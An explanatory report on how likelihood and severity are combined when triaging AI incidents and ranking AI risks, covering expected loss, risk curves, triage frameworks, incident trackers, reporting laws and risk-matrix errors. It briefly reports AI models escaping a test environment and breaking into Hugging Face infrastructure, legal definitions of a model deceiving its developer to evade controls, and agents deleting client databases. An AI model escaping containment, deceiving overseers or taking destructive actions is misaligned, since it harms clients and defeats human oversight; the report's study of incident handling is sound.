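# Combining likelihood and severity estimates when triaging AI incidents and ranking AI risks

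## What do likelihood and severity mean, and why are they multiplied?

Risk prioritisation means deciding which possible harms to deal with first. Organisations that build or run AI systems usually face more possible harms than their staff can work on. For example, a chatbot may give bad medical advice, an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) may delete a client's files, or someone may use a model to write fraudulent emails. The common method is to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then combine the two estimates into one measure of priority, often by multiplying them. Nuclear engineers and insurers used this method long before AI companies did, and most of its vocabulary comes from them.

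People combine likelihood and severity estimates both in risk registers and in incident triage. A risk register is an organisation's list of possible harms, each with estimates, an owner and a priority. Incident triage means deciding which reported events to deal with first and how strongly to respond. Both use the terms likelihood and severity, though likelihood means something different once an event has happened.

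### Likelihood

Likelihood is how probable a harmful event is in a stated period, or how many such events to expect in it. ISO 31073, the international risk management vocabulary reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines it in deliberately broad terms as the "chance of something happening", whether measured or judged, in words or in numbers. Two narrower terms are probability, which is a number from 0 to 1, and frequency, which is the number of events per unit of time, in the past or future.

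Frequency and probability differ in kind as well as scale. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat frequency as the result of repeated trials, which someone could in principle measure, and probability as a degree of confidence. They define that confidence using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Confidence depends on information. Their example is a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake put in it. He would have thought it safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A likelihood in a risk register also reflects what the estimator knew at the time, so it is of little use without the estimator's name and the date.

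Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later explained when to use frequency and when to use probability. Frequency suits a situation that repeats, and probability suits one that happens once, such as a mission to Mars. Where a situation repeats but nobody yet knows how often the harm occurs, he preferred a probability curve over the possible frequencies. Much of AI risk is of this last kind, because people use the systems millions of times a day but the record of harm is short.

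Confusing frequency with probability can give the wrong average annual loss. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of *f* a year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). The two numbers are nearly equal for rare events but differ widely for common ones. A frequency of 0.004 a year gives a probability of 0.4%, while a frequency of 4 a year gives a probability of 98%. In the second case, a manager who multiplies a $50,000 loss per event by 0.98 gets about $49,000 a year, when the true average is $200,000.

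A likelihood also needs a time period. A 10% chance over one year means about ten times as much risk per year as a 10% chance over ten years. Even careful people leave the period out. Kaplan's example of a fire or explosion has a likelihood of .01% but no period.

A likelihood estimate also needs a unit of exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Suppose one AI assistant had six harmful events last year in 30 million sessions, and another had two in one million. The second had ten times as many harmful events per session, and at the same rate it would produce about 60 a year if its use grew to 30 million sessions. Safety engineers have long worked with rates of this kind. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists the Fatal Accident Rate, which is the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. The UK Ministry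 of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for people who buy and run military equipment, warns that estimates for different systems may not be comparable even on a common scale, because the number of people exposed and the rate of use differ.

Once estimates specify a period and a unit, a team can check them against events. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a team gives 40 separate register entries a 5% chance each for the coming year, about two should happen. If eight happen, the team's likelihoods were probably too low.

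### Severity

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, measured in money, deaths or on a graded scale. Only events have a severity in this sense. "A criminal uses the model to break into a customer's network" describes an event with a frequency and a severity, while "the model can write malware" describes a source of danger. A risk register that lists only capabilities therefore has no likelihoods or severities to multiply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also treats the capabilities of AI models as sources of risk rather than risks.

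One event can do several kinds of harm. Kaplan's fire costs $100,000, injures two people, pollutes the surroundings and embarrasses the owner. To rank the fire against a data leak, someone has to express all of this in one unit, usually money, which is a value judgement. Some harms are very hard to convert this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names discrimination and human rights violations as harms that are hard to capture in clear estimates, even on graded scales.

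Severity also varies from one event to the next. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a fire, which can cause anything from no harm to many deaths. Likelihood should be multiplied by the average severity over all such events, rather than the severity of the typical or worst case.

### The product

Expected loss is the average harm per period, calculated by multiplying frequency by average severity. The units are consistent, since events per year times dollars per event gives dollars per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, gives the same result in euros per year.

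A company's risk register might have two entries. In the first, its support assistant wrongly promises refunds 4 times a year, at a cost of $50,000 each time. In the second, an attacker takes over its whole agent platform once in 250 years (a frequency of 0.004 a year), at a cost of $50 million.

4 × $50,000 = $200,000 a year

0.004 × $50,000,000 = $200,000 a year

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the average yearly cost over a long period. In 1,000 years at these rates, the company would have 4,000 refund mistakes and 4 takeovers, and each group would cost it $200 million in total. Doubling either the frequency or the severity doubles the cost, which multiplication reflects and adding two scores would not. The product is also in dollars per year, so it can be compared with the price of a safeguard. If a check costs $60,000 a year and halves the refund mistakes, it saves $100,000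 a year and is worth having.

Analysts can split the factors further. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar approach to AI misuse, in which analysts estimate how often someone starts an attack, the probability that it succeeds at every step, and how much damage follows. With 2,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, the expected loss is again $200,000. Splitting the estimate shows where a safeguard would act. For example, a filter on sign-ups lowers the number of attempts, and a spending limit on each account lowers the damage.

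The average is a good guide only if the losses repeat and the company can afford them. Refund mistakes cost the company about $200,000 most years, which it can plan for. The takeover meets neither condition. There is a 96% chance that a decade passes without one, so the company's accounts will almost never show the average, and if the company has $20 million in reserve, one takeover would bankrupt it. Only someone who holds many such risks can expect yearly losses near the average. Among 250 similar companies, about one takeover happens each year, and $200,000 from each company covers it, provided the takeovers do not all come at once. Aven and colleagues write that expected consequences can be informative "for large populations and individual risk, but not otherwise". The two entries have the same average but very different spreads of yearly outcomes, which actuaries measure separately.

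### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

Kaplan and Garrick thought the popular formula, risk as probability times consequence, misleading. Their own definition starts from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

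The table below applies this to the same company, with two more scenarios. All figures are invented, and likelihood is expressed as a frequency.

| Scenario | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year | Events a year at least this costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant promises a wrong refund | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 4.224 |
| Assistant shows one customer another's data | 0.2 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 0.224 |
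| Agent deletes a client's database | 0.02 | $5 million | $100,000 | 0.024 |
| Attacker takes over the agent platform | 0.004 | $50 million | $200,000 | 0.004 |

With the scenarios sorted from least to most damaging, each entry in the last column is the sum of the frequencies in its row and all the rows below it. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these sums against loss the risk curve. A manager can read from it that the company should expect a loss of $500,000 or more about once in four and a half years, and one of $5 million or more about once in 42 years.

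The expected losses across the set add up to $600,000 a year. A different company, whose only risk is an assistant that makes 12 refund mistakes a year, has the same expected loss but will never lose more than $50,000 at a time. The total doesn't show how large the losses can get, or which scenario is responsible and therefore what to do about it.

Multiplying the estimates also hides how uncertain they are. Nobody has observed the agent platform for 250 years, so the true frequency of a takeover might be 0.0004 or 0.04 a year, which puts the expected loss anywhere from $20,000 to $2 million a year. Kaplan and Garrick represented this uncertainty with a family of curves, each for a stated degree of confidence. On the 90% curve, for example, an analyst can look up the frequency for losses of a given size and be 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher.

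They also answered critics who worried about scenarios that analysts had failed to imagine. They proposed adding a row called "other" and estimating it like the rest, from the evidence that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of experience so far. This works tolerably for nuclear plants, which run for decades with much the same design, but less well for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for systems with open-ended uses, and years without incident on an earlier model are limited evidence about a new one. Including an "other" row with a generous estimate is still better than leaving it out, which amounts to an estimate of zero.

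Kaplan and Garrick accepted that a single number makes risks easy to compare, but warned that using one causes "a great loss of information". They preferred to put the two curves side by side and ask whether the safer option is worth its extra cost. That is good advice for choosing between two reactor designs, but it is less practical for ranking a register of 200 entries in an hour-long meeting. A sensible reading of their objection is that the register should keep the scenario, likelihood and severity of each entry, so that anyone can calculate the product, instead of storing only the product.

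### What the official definitions require

Standards and laws mostly combine likelihood and severity without specifying that they should be multiplied. ISO 31073 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good effects, and the level of a risk as a "combination" of consequences and their likelihood. The ISO/IEC safety guide covers only harm and defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has almost the same definition, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows, and the definition remains in the July 2026 consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, describes risk as a "composite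 measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and as "a function of" harm and likelihood. NIST is now revising the framework.

A company can satisfy all these definitions without multiplying anything. A risk matrix, the grid that turns a likelihood grade and a severity grade into one priority level, counts as a combination, and so does a full risk curve. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models allows scores, matrices and probability distributions, and that the international standard on assessment techniques does not require a single value. This flexibility allows both good and bad methods, and two companies can report "high" risks under the same law but mean quite different things.

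### An entry in a register and an incident

In a risk register, likelihood is the chance that something will happen, or happen again, over a coming period. Once an incident has occurred, the probability of the harm already done is 1, so multiplying by it adds nothing. It is still uncertain whether the event will recur, spread to other systems or users, or escalate into something worse. Aven and colleagues use a similar term, vulnerability, one sense of which is risk given that some event has already occurred. Nuclear engineers make the same kind of estimate. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of an emergency coolant pump found to have been broken. Analysts can set the pump to "failed" in the plant's risk model and see how much closer to an accident the plant has been.

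Suppose an AI company receives two incident reports on the same morning. In the first, an agent has deleted a client's database, at a cost of $400,000. The company has switched the agent off, the client has rebuilt the data, and no other copy of the agent is running. In the second, the support assistant has shown one customer another customer's records, at a cost of $20,000. The fault is still live and causes about three such leaks a week, which cost about $60,000 in total. There is a 10% chance that the same fault is present in another product, where it would cost $800,000, and a 2% chance that the leaked records let an attacker into a customer's systems, at a cost of $5 million. If the repair takes two weeks, the expected further loss is $120,000 from continued leaks, $80,000 from the other product and $100,000 from an attack, or $300,000 in total.

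The deleted database ranks first by harm done, with twenty times as much as the leak. But the leak ranks first by the loss that a quick response can still prevent, and hardly anyone needs to work on the database today. The second ranking is the right one for assigning responders, and the weekly figure is the useful part of it because it measures the loss from each week of delay.

Harm that has already happened still matters for other purposes. Under the AI Act, an event counts as a "serious incident" because of its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Likelihood is not part of the definition. NIST says that when severe harms are actually occurring, developers should safely stop developing and deploying a system until they can manage the risk. A past event is also evidence about the future. If the agent platform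 with an estimated takeover frequency of 0.004 a year suffers a takeover in its first year, either the company was very unlucky or its estimate was wrong, and it should review the register entry as soon as the emergency is over.

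## How do AI incident triage schemes combine the two today?

Triage schemes can combine likelihood and severity by four rules:

- Product: multiply the two estimates and rank incidents by the result.
- Matrix cell: grade both estimates and read the priority off a risk matrix.
- Maximum: grade each kind of harm separately (injury, money, privacy and so on) and use the worst grade for the whole incident. Likelihood plays no part.
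- Severity gate, then likelihood: pick out the incidents above a set severity, and use likelihood only to order those.

Risk registers usually multiply likelihood by severity or combine them in a matrix. Most AI incident schemes use the highest severity rating, or a gate with no likelihood step after it, so they rank incidents by severity alone. Those that do include likelihood usually measure it by counting similar earlier incidents.

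### Eight criteria in order

The most detailed public proposal comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their framework is for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor takes the incident through eight criteria in sequence:

1. Causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor of that? If it was not, discard the incident.
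2. Scope: do existing rules exclude the area, as some do for military use? If so, discard.
3. Immediate escalation: did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whatever the harm so far.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together as one cluster.
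5. Harm: does the harm belong to a recognised category, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Cross-border spread: does containing the incident take international coordination? If so, and the harm is at Level 4 or above, escalate.
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? If so, issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering support.

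This scheme screens incidents by severity and makes very little use of likelihood after that. The confidence level in the first criterion refers to whether AI caused the event, and nobody estimates the chance of further harm. The list in the third criterion rests on a judgement about likelihood, but the designers made that judgement in advance. They argue for escalating before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification.

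Pattern detection accounts for frequency by raising the severity grade. In one test case, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole series reaches 4 or 5. The effect resembles multiplying the number of events by the harm of each, but it applies only to events that have already happened more than once, so it doesn't raise the grade of a first near miss.

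The team tried the framework on ten incidents and variations of them. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One alert was for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers reached an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored 2 or 3 and the potential harm 4 or 5. The team discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A product rule would instead have reduced the plot's priority in proportion to the chance that AI had contributed. With a harm that large, even a 10% chance might have kept it on the list.

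The test covered only ten incidents, and the framework's designers ran it themselves. The paper reports that the deepfake cluster and a cluster of psychological harm to chatbot users passed the severity gate once the assessors had pooled the cases, although neither reached Level 4 in any single category on the scale's quantified descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no method for adding those up. Both escalations therefore seem to depend on the assessors' judgement that the combined harm was severe.

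### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The largest grading exercise covers about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, to which specialists and members of the public submit reports of harm from AI systems. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that uses a language model to sort these reports by type of risk and grade their harm. The tool grew into the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, and the company Arcola AI now builds and runs its language-model pipeline.

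The tracker has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from a harm taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the MIT team added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The model grades each incident in every category but does not grade likelihood. A user can count how many incidents reach a given level, but reporting is voluntary, so the count partly reflects what people choose to submit. Each grade covers a single incident, so the grades miss harms that build up across many events.

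The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the model grades with human ones. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. Eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The update measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a large disagreement (1 against 4) much more than a small one (2 against 3).

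The two people's agreement on severity was only 0.31, conventionally rated "fair". Several models agreed with the consensus at least that well under their original instructions. That is a low standard, and the comparison somewhat favours the models, because a label two people have settled by discussion is a steadier target than either person's first answer. On a separate task, placing incidents in the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human level on everything. However, the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans to hold back some human-graded incidents for later checks.

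Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time, against 69% for the least consistent model. Consistency makes trends easier to follow, but a consistent model can repeat the same mistake, and other models may make it too. In June the production model was still the older Claude Sonnet 4, and the team planned next to regrade the whole database with a better model. The human result matters most for triage, because if two trained readers of the same report agree only fairly well on how bad the harm was, a one-grade difference between two incidents is a weak reason to put one first.

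### Taking the worst grade

The MIT tracker keeps its 13 grades separate, so a user who wants a single ranking has to combine them, usually by taking the worst grade. The AI Incident Database's overall severity scale works this way. Harm is "severe" if either a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties were significantly disrupted across a region or country.

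The maximum rule is quick, and it saves the assessor from deciding how much financial loss is as bad as an injury. It also keeps lower grades in other categories from offsetting a severe one. But it doesn't add harms together, so an incident at Level 3 in five categories gets the same overall grade as an incident at Level 3 in only one.

The database's scale also counts harm that "nearly occurred" at the same level as harm that did. A near miss that could have killed a few people is rated "severe" whether a repeat is probable or almost impossible. Rating near misses this way amounts to setting the chance of harm to 1, whereas counting only actual harm would set it to 0. AI Harmonics (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks harms using ordered severity grades from incident data, which requires no precise numerical estimates.

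### Legal reporting triggers

Incident reporting laws are also a kind of triage, since they determine which events a company must report to the authorities and how fast.

| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any of four kinds of harm from a high-risk AI system | 15 days after the company becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In force, but the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 |
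| California SB 53 | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, or facts that give a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The EU definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Here, "likelihood" refers to whether the system caused an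 incident that has already happened. The provider must carry out a risk assessment only after reporting the incident, and that assessment could include an estimate of future harm.

Article 73 currently has little to apply to, because the amending regulation of July 2026 (EUR-Lex) delays the classification of high-risk systems and the main duties on them. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published the final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

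In the EU, a separate reporting duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The draft guidance does not cover this duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and lists data on related near misses among the contents of a report. Near misses are therefore supporting evidence once a serious incident has happened, and do not trigger a report by themselves.

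In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

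AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines critical safety incidents for frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident is any of these: unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident of certain kinds could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses.

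These thresholds apply separately, so an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage meets neither. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once someone is hurt. Deception by the model is the only one of the four types that requires no injury or damage, and the only one that depends on a change in risk.

The 24-hour deadline comes closest to applying a threshold first and then considering likelihood. An incident must qualify as critical, and if it also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline drops from 15 days to 24 hours.

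New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot wait until it is certain, but as in the EU, the uncertainty is about what has already happened.

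### Why schemes leave likelihood out

There are good reasons to rank incidents by harm alone. Assessors can see the harm that has occurred, but they have to estimate the chance of more when they have only just learned of the fault. Triage also leaves little time for questions that take long to answer. Gomez and colleagues left the intentions of the people involved out of their criteria, partly because assessors can rarely determine them at that stage. The chance of recurrence is often just as unclear. Assessors already agree poorly on severity, and a second rough grade would add more errors.

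Probability thresholds are also poorly suited to legal reporting duties, because a company must know whether it is breaking the law and a regulator must be able to check. "Report any death" is easy to check, but "report any event with more than a 5% chance of causing a death" leaves the estimate to the company. Developers see most of the early warnings but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them, so some would choose an estimate just below the threshold.

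The main argument against this approach is that near misses rank low or drop out, although they often give warning before anyone is harmed. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as an aim of Article 73, but a duty that starts only after a death or a serious disruption cannot do much to detect risks early. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. By contrast, no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues.

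Some designs avoid the problem without asking for a probability. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) grades actual harm (incident, serious incident, disaster) separately from potential harm (hazard, serious hazard), so near misses and real injuries are not ranked on the same scale. For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, or normal rate, and escalating when the actual rate rises well above it. Banks already monitor fraud this way. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because that figure is always above zero, the trigger would have to be a rise, perhaps to 0.1%. A tolerance uses frequency directly, but it would need agreed categories and regular data from several developers, which do not yet exist.

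### One near miss under the four rules

Suppose a company's coding agent, while tidying a client's server, issues a command that would delete the client's order database. A technician who happens to be watching cancels it, and the incident costs $2,000 in staff time. Engineers repeat the job 500 times on a test copy, and the agent issues the command twice. Forty clients will each run the job once before the repair is ready, with nobody watching. The company should therefore expect 40 × 2/500 = 0.16 deletions, which means a 15% chance of at least one, and each deletion would cost $6 million on average. The same morning, the company learns that its support assistant has promised wrong refunds, which have cost $80,000 so far and will cost another $30,000 before the repair.

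The company grades severity as 1 for losses under $10,000, 2 up to $100,000, 3 up to $1 million, 4 up to $10 million and 5 above that. Incidents of grade 4 or higher pass its gate, and those with a chance of harm above 5% get a responder the same day. The last column shows the situation after 39 of the 40 clients have switched the agent off, which cuts the expected number of deletions to 0.004.

| Rule | Ranking on harm so far | Ranking on harm still to come | After 39 clients switch off |
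|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Refunds first ($80,000 against $2,000) | Near miss first ($960,000 against $30,000) | Refunds first ($30,000 against $24,000) |
| Matrix cell | Refunds first ("medium" against "low") | Near miss first ("high" against "medium") | Tie (both "medium") |
| Maximum | Refunds first (grade 2 against 1) | Near miss first (grade 4 against 2) | Near miss first (grade 4 against 2) |
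| Severity gate, then likelihood | Neither passes | Near miss passes and gets a responder today | Near miss passes but can wait |

The choice between past and possible harm matters more in this example than the choice of rule. All four rules rank the near miss first when they score harm still to come, and none does when they score harm so far. For harm still to come, the rules disagree only when the chance of harm becomes small. The maximum rule then still ranks the near miss first, because a smaller chance doesn't lower its score.

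The estimate of 0.16 comes from two failures in 500 trials, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But the refunds would have the larger expected loss only if the estimate were more than thirty times too high. A rough likelihood is enough when the severities are this far apart, which weakens the argument that triage teams should leave likelihood out because they cannot estimate it well.

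The existing schemes would treat this near miss very differently. It would probably warrant an alert under the eight criteria, since the same fault affects other clients. The MIT tracker would grade it negligible in every category, if anyone reported it. It would rate at least moderate on the AI Incident Database's overall scale because it nearly affected a client's financial interests. The company would have no duty to report it under Article 73, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

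## When does a likelihood-times-severity score put risks in the wrong order?

Many organisations grade likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the grades. The product is not an expected loss, and ranking by it can put a small risk above one ten times larger.

### Multiplying grades

Each grade usually stands for a much larger quantity than the grade below it. A company might use this scale, where every step is a factor of ten:

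| Grade | Likelihood (events a year) | Severity (loss per event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $1 million |
| 4 | 1 | $10 million |
| 5 | 10 | $100 million |

Multiplying likelihood and severity grades can rank a risk above one with a larger expected loss. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 and has an expected loss of $10,000 a year, while a rare disaster with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores only 5 but has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The method can also give different scores to risks with the same expected loss. A risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5 and has an expected loss of 10 × $10,000 = $100,000 a year, while a risk with grades 3 and 3 scores 9 and has an expected loss of 0.1 × $1 million, which is also $100,000.

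The grades on this scale are powers of ten, and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so the company should add the grades. Grades 5 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 5 all total 6, while grades 2 and 3 total 5 and correctly rank lower. If the two scales have different step sizes, the grades need weights. With fivefold steps in likelihood and hundredfold steps in severity, one severity grade is worth nearly three likelihood grades.

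Multiplying likelihood and severity grades tends to rank risks that are middling on both scales above risks that are extreme on one and low on the other. This is a bad bias for AI risks, because the extreme ones include both constant small harms and rare disasters.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains the error using S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, gives only an order, so adding or multiplying its values is meaningless. Probabilities and weights are on ratio scales, which allow multiplication. Adding grades is sound only when each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a known factor, and a scale of damage to "democratic norms" has no such factor. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, adds its grades for severity, exposure and controllability, which suits scales that are roughly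 logarithmic.

Weights can also hide a value judgement. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and severity 0.6, without a stated reason. Wall describes the scores as weighted products, but they are weighted sums. For example, "almost certain" (5) and "negligible" (1) score 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The weights therefore make one severity step worth one and a half likelihood steps, whereas in a product they would not affect the ranking, because they would multiply every score by 0.24.

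### Graded scores for AI

AI companies and researchers use multiplied grades too. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and the other four factors are each 0.5, 1 or 2. The severity part covers how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not how many people it hurts or what it costs. A sudden, permanent loss of one customer's photos therefore has the same severity as a sudden, permanent loss of a hospital's records. The formula also treats a "high probability" as four times a "very low" one, when the true ratio could be in the thousands. The document's template gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of the grades can produce, since the nearest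 possible scores are 48 and 64.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA 0% for how precisely it defines its risk modelling method, because it is unclear how assessors arrive at the score for each component.

*CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring AI vulnerabilities, first multiplies a likelihood of 0 to 5 by an impact of 0 to 5. Likelihood comes from the percentile rank of incident counts in the AI Incident Database, and the top quarter scores 5. A type of incident with 1,000 reports could therefore get the same likelihood score as one with 50. Impact starts at 4 but drops to 3 for incidents that the MIT tracker flags as high severity, which seems backwards.

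### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique of risk matrices, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices have poor resolution: they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem called range compression, and sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

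Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency grade, but the severity of the one-ounce spill is graded negligible and that of the ten-pound spill marginal or worse, so the weekly leak gets the higher risk rating. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

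Better grade boundaries cannot remove these errors completely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains that risks with the same product of probability and severity lie on a downward-sloping curve, while cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Every cell therefore contains risks of different sizes, and some risks in a higher-rated cell are smaller than some in a lower-rated one.

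Cox's most serious result is for risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Suppose a grid measures probability *p* and severity *c* from 0 to 1 and splits both at 0.5. Risks below 0.5 on both are low, risks above 0.5 on both are high, and the rest are medium. Suppose also that every risk in the register lies on the line p = 0.75 − c. Here are two of them:

- *p* = 0.65 and *c* = 0.10: medium, with a product of 0.065
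- *p* = 0.37 and *c* = 0.38: low, with a product of 0.14

The matrix has these two in the wrong order, and the same is true of every such pair. The product on this line is

c(0.75 − c) = 0.1406 − (c − 0.375)²

so it is largest at *c* = 0.375 and shrinks as *c* moves away in either direction. Low risks have *c* between 0.25 and 0.5, which is within 0.125 of the peak, so their products are all above 0.125. Medium risks are further from the peak, so their products are all below 0.125. Every medium risk on the line is therefore smaller than every low one.

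If the severities are spread evenly along the line, one third of the risks are rated low and two thirds medium. Two risks picked at random get different ratings 4/9 of the time, and the matrix then always ranks them in the wrong order. They tie the other 5/9 of the time, and breaking the tie with a coin toss is right half the time. Using the matrix this way identifies the larger risk 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin for every pair.

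The same reversal occurs whenever *p* and *c* add up to a constant between 0.5 and 1, but if the constant is above 1, the grid correctly ranks every high risk above every medium one. A negative relation between likelihood and severity can therefore make the ranking worse than random, but does not always do so.

A negative correlation between frequency and severity is common, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst events. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's result on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was −0.81, and the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix put no real infection in the wrong category, and reversals appeared only after the team added four invented infections,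 with values taken from a curve fitted to the data. The team also assigned the severities by judgement, so the test is fairly weak, but it suggests that the worst case is less common in practice than the theory might imply.

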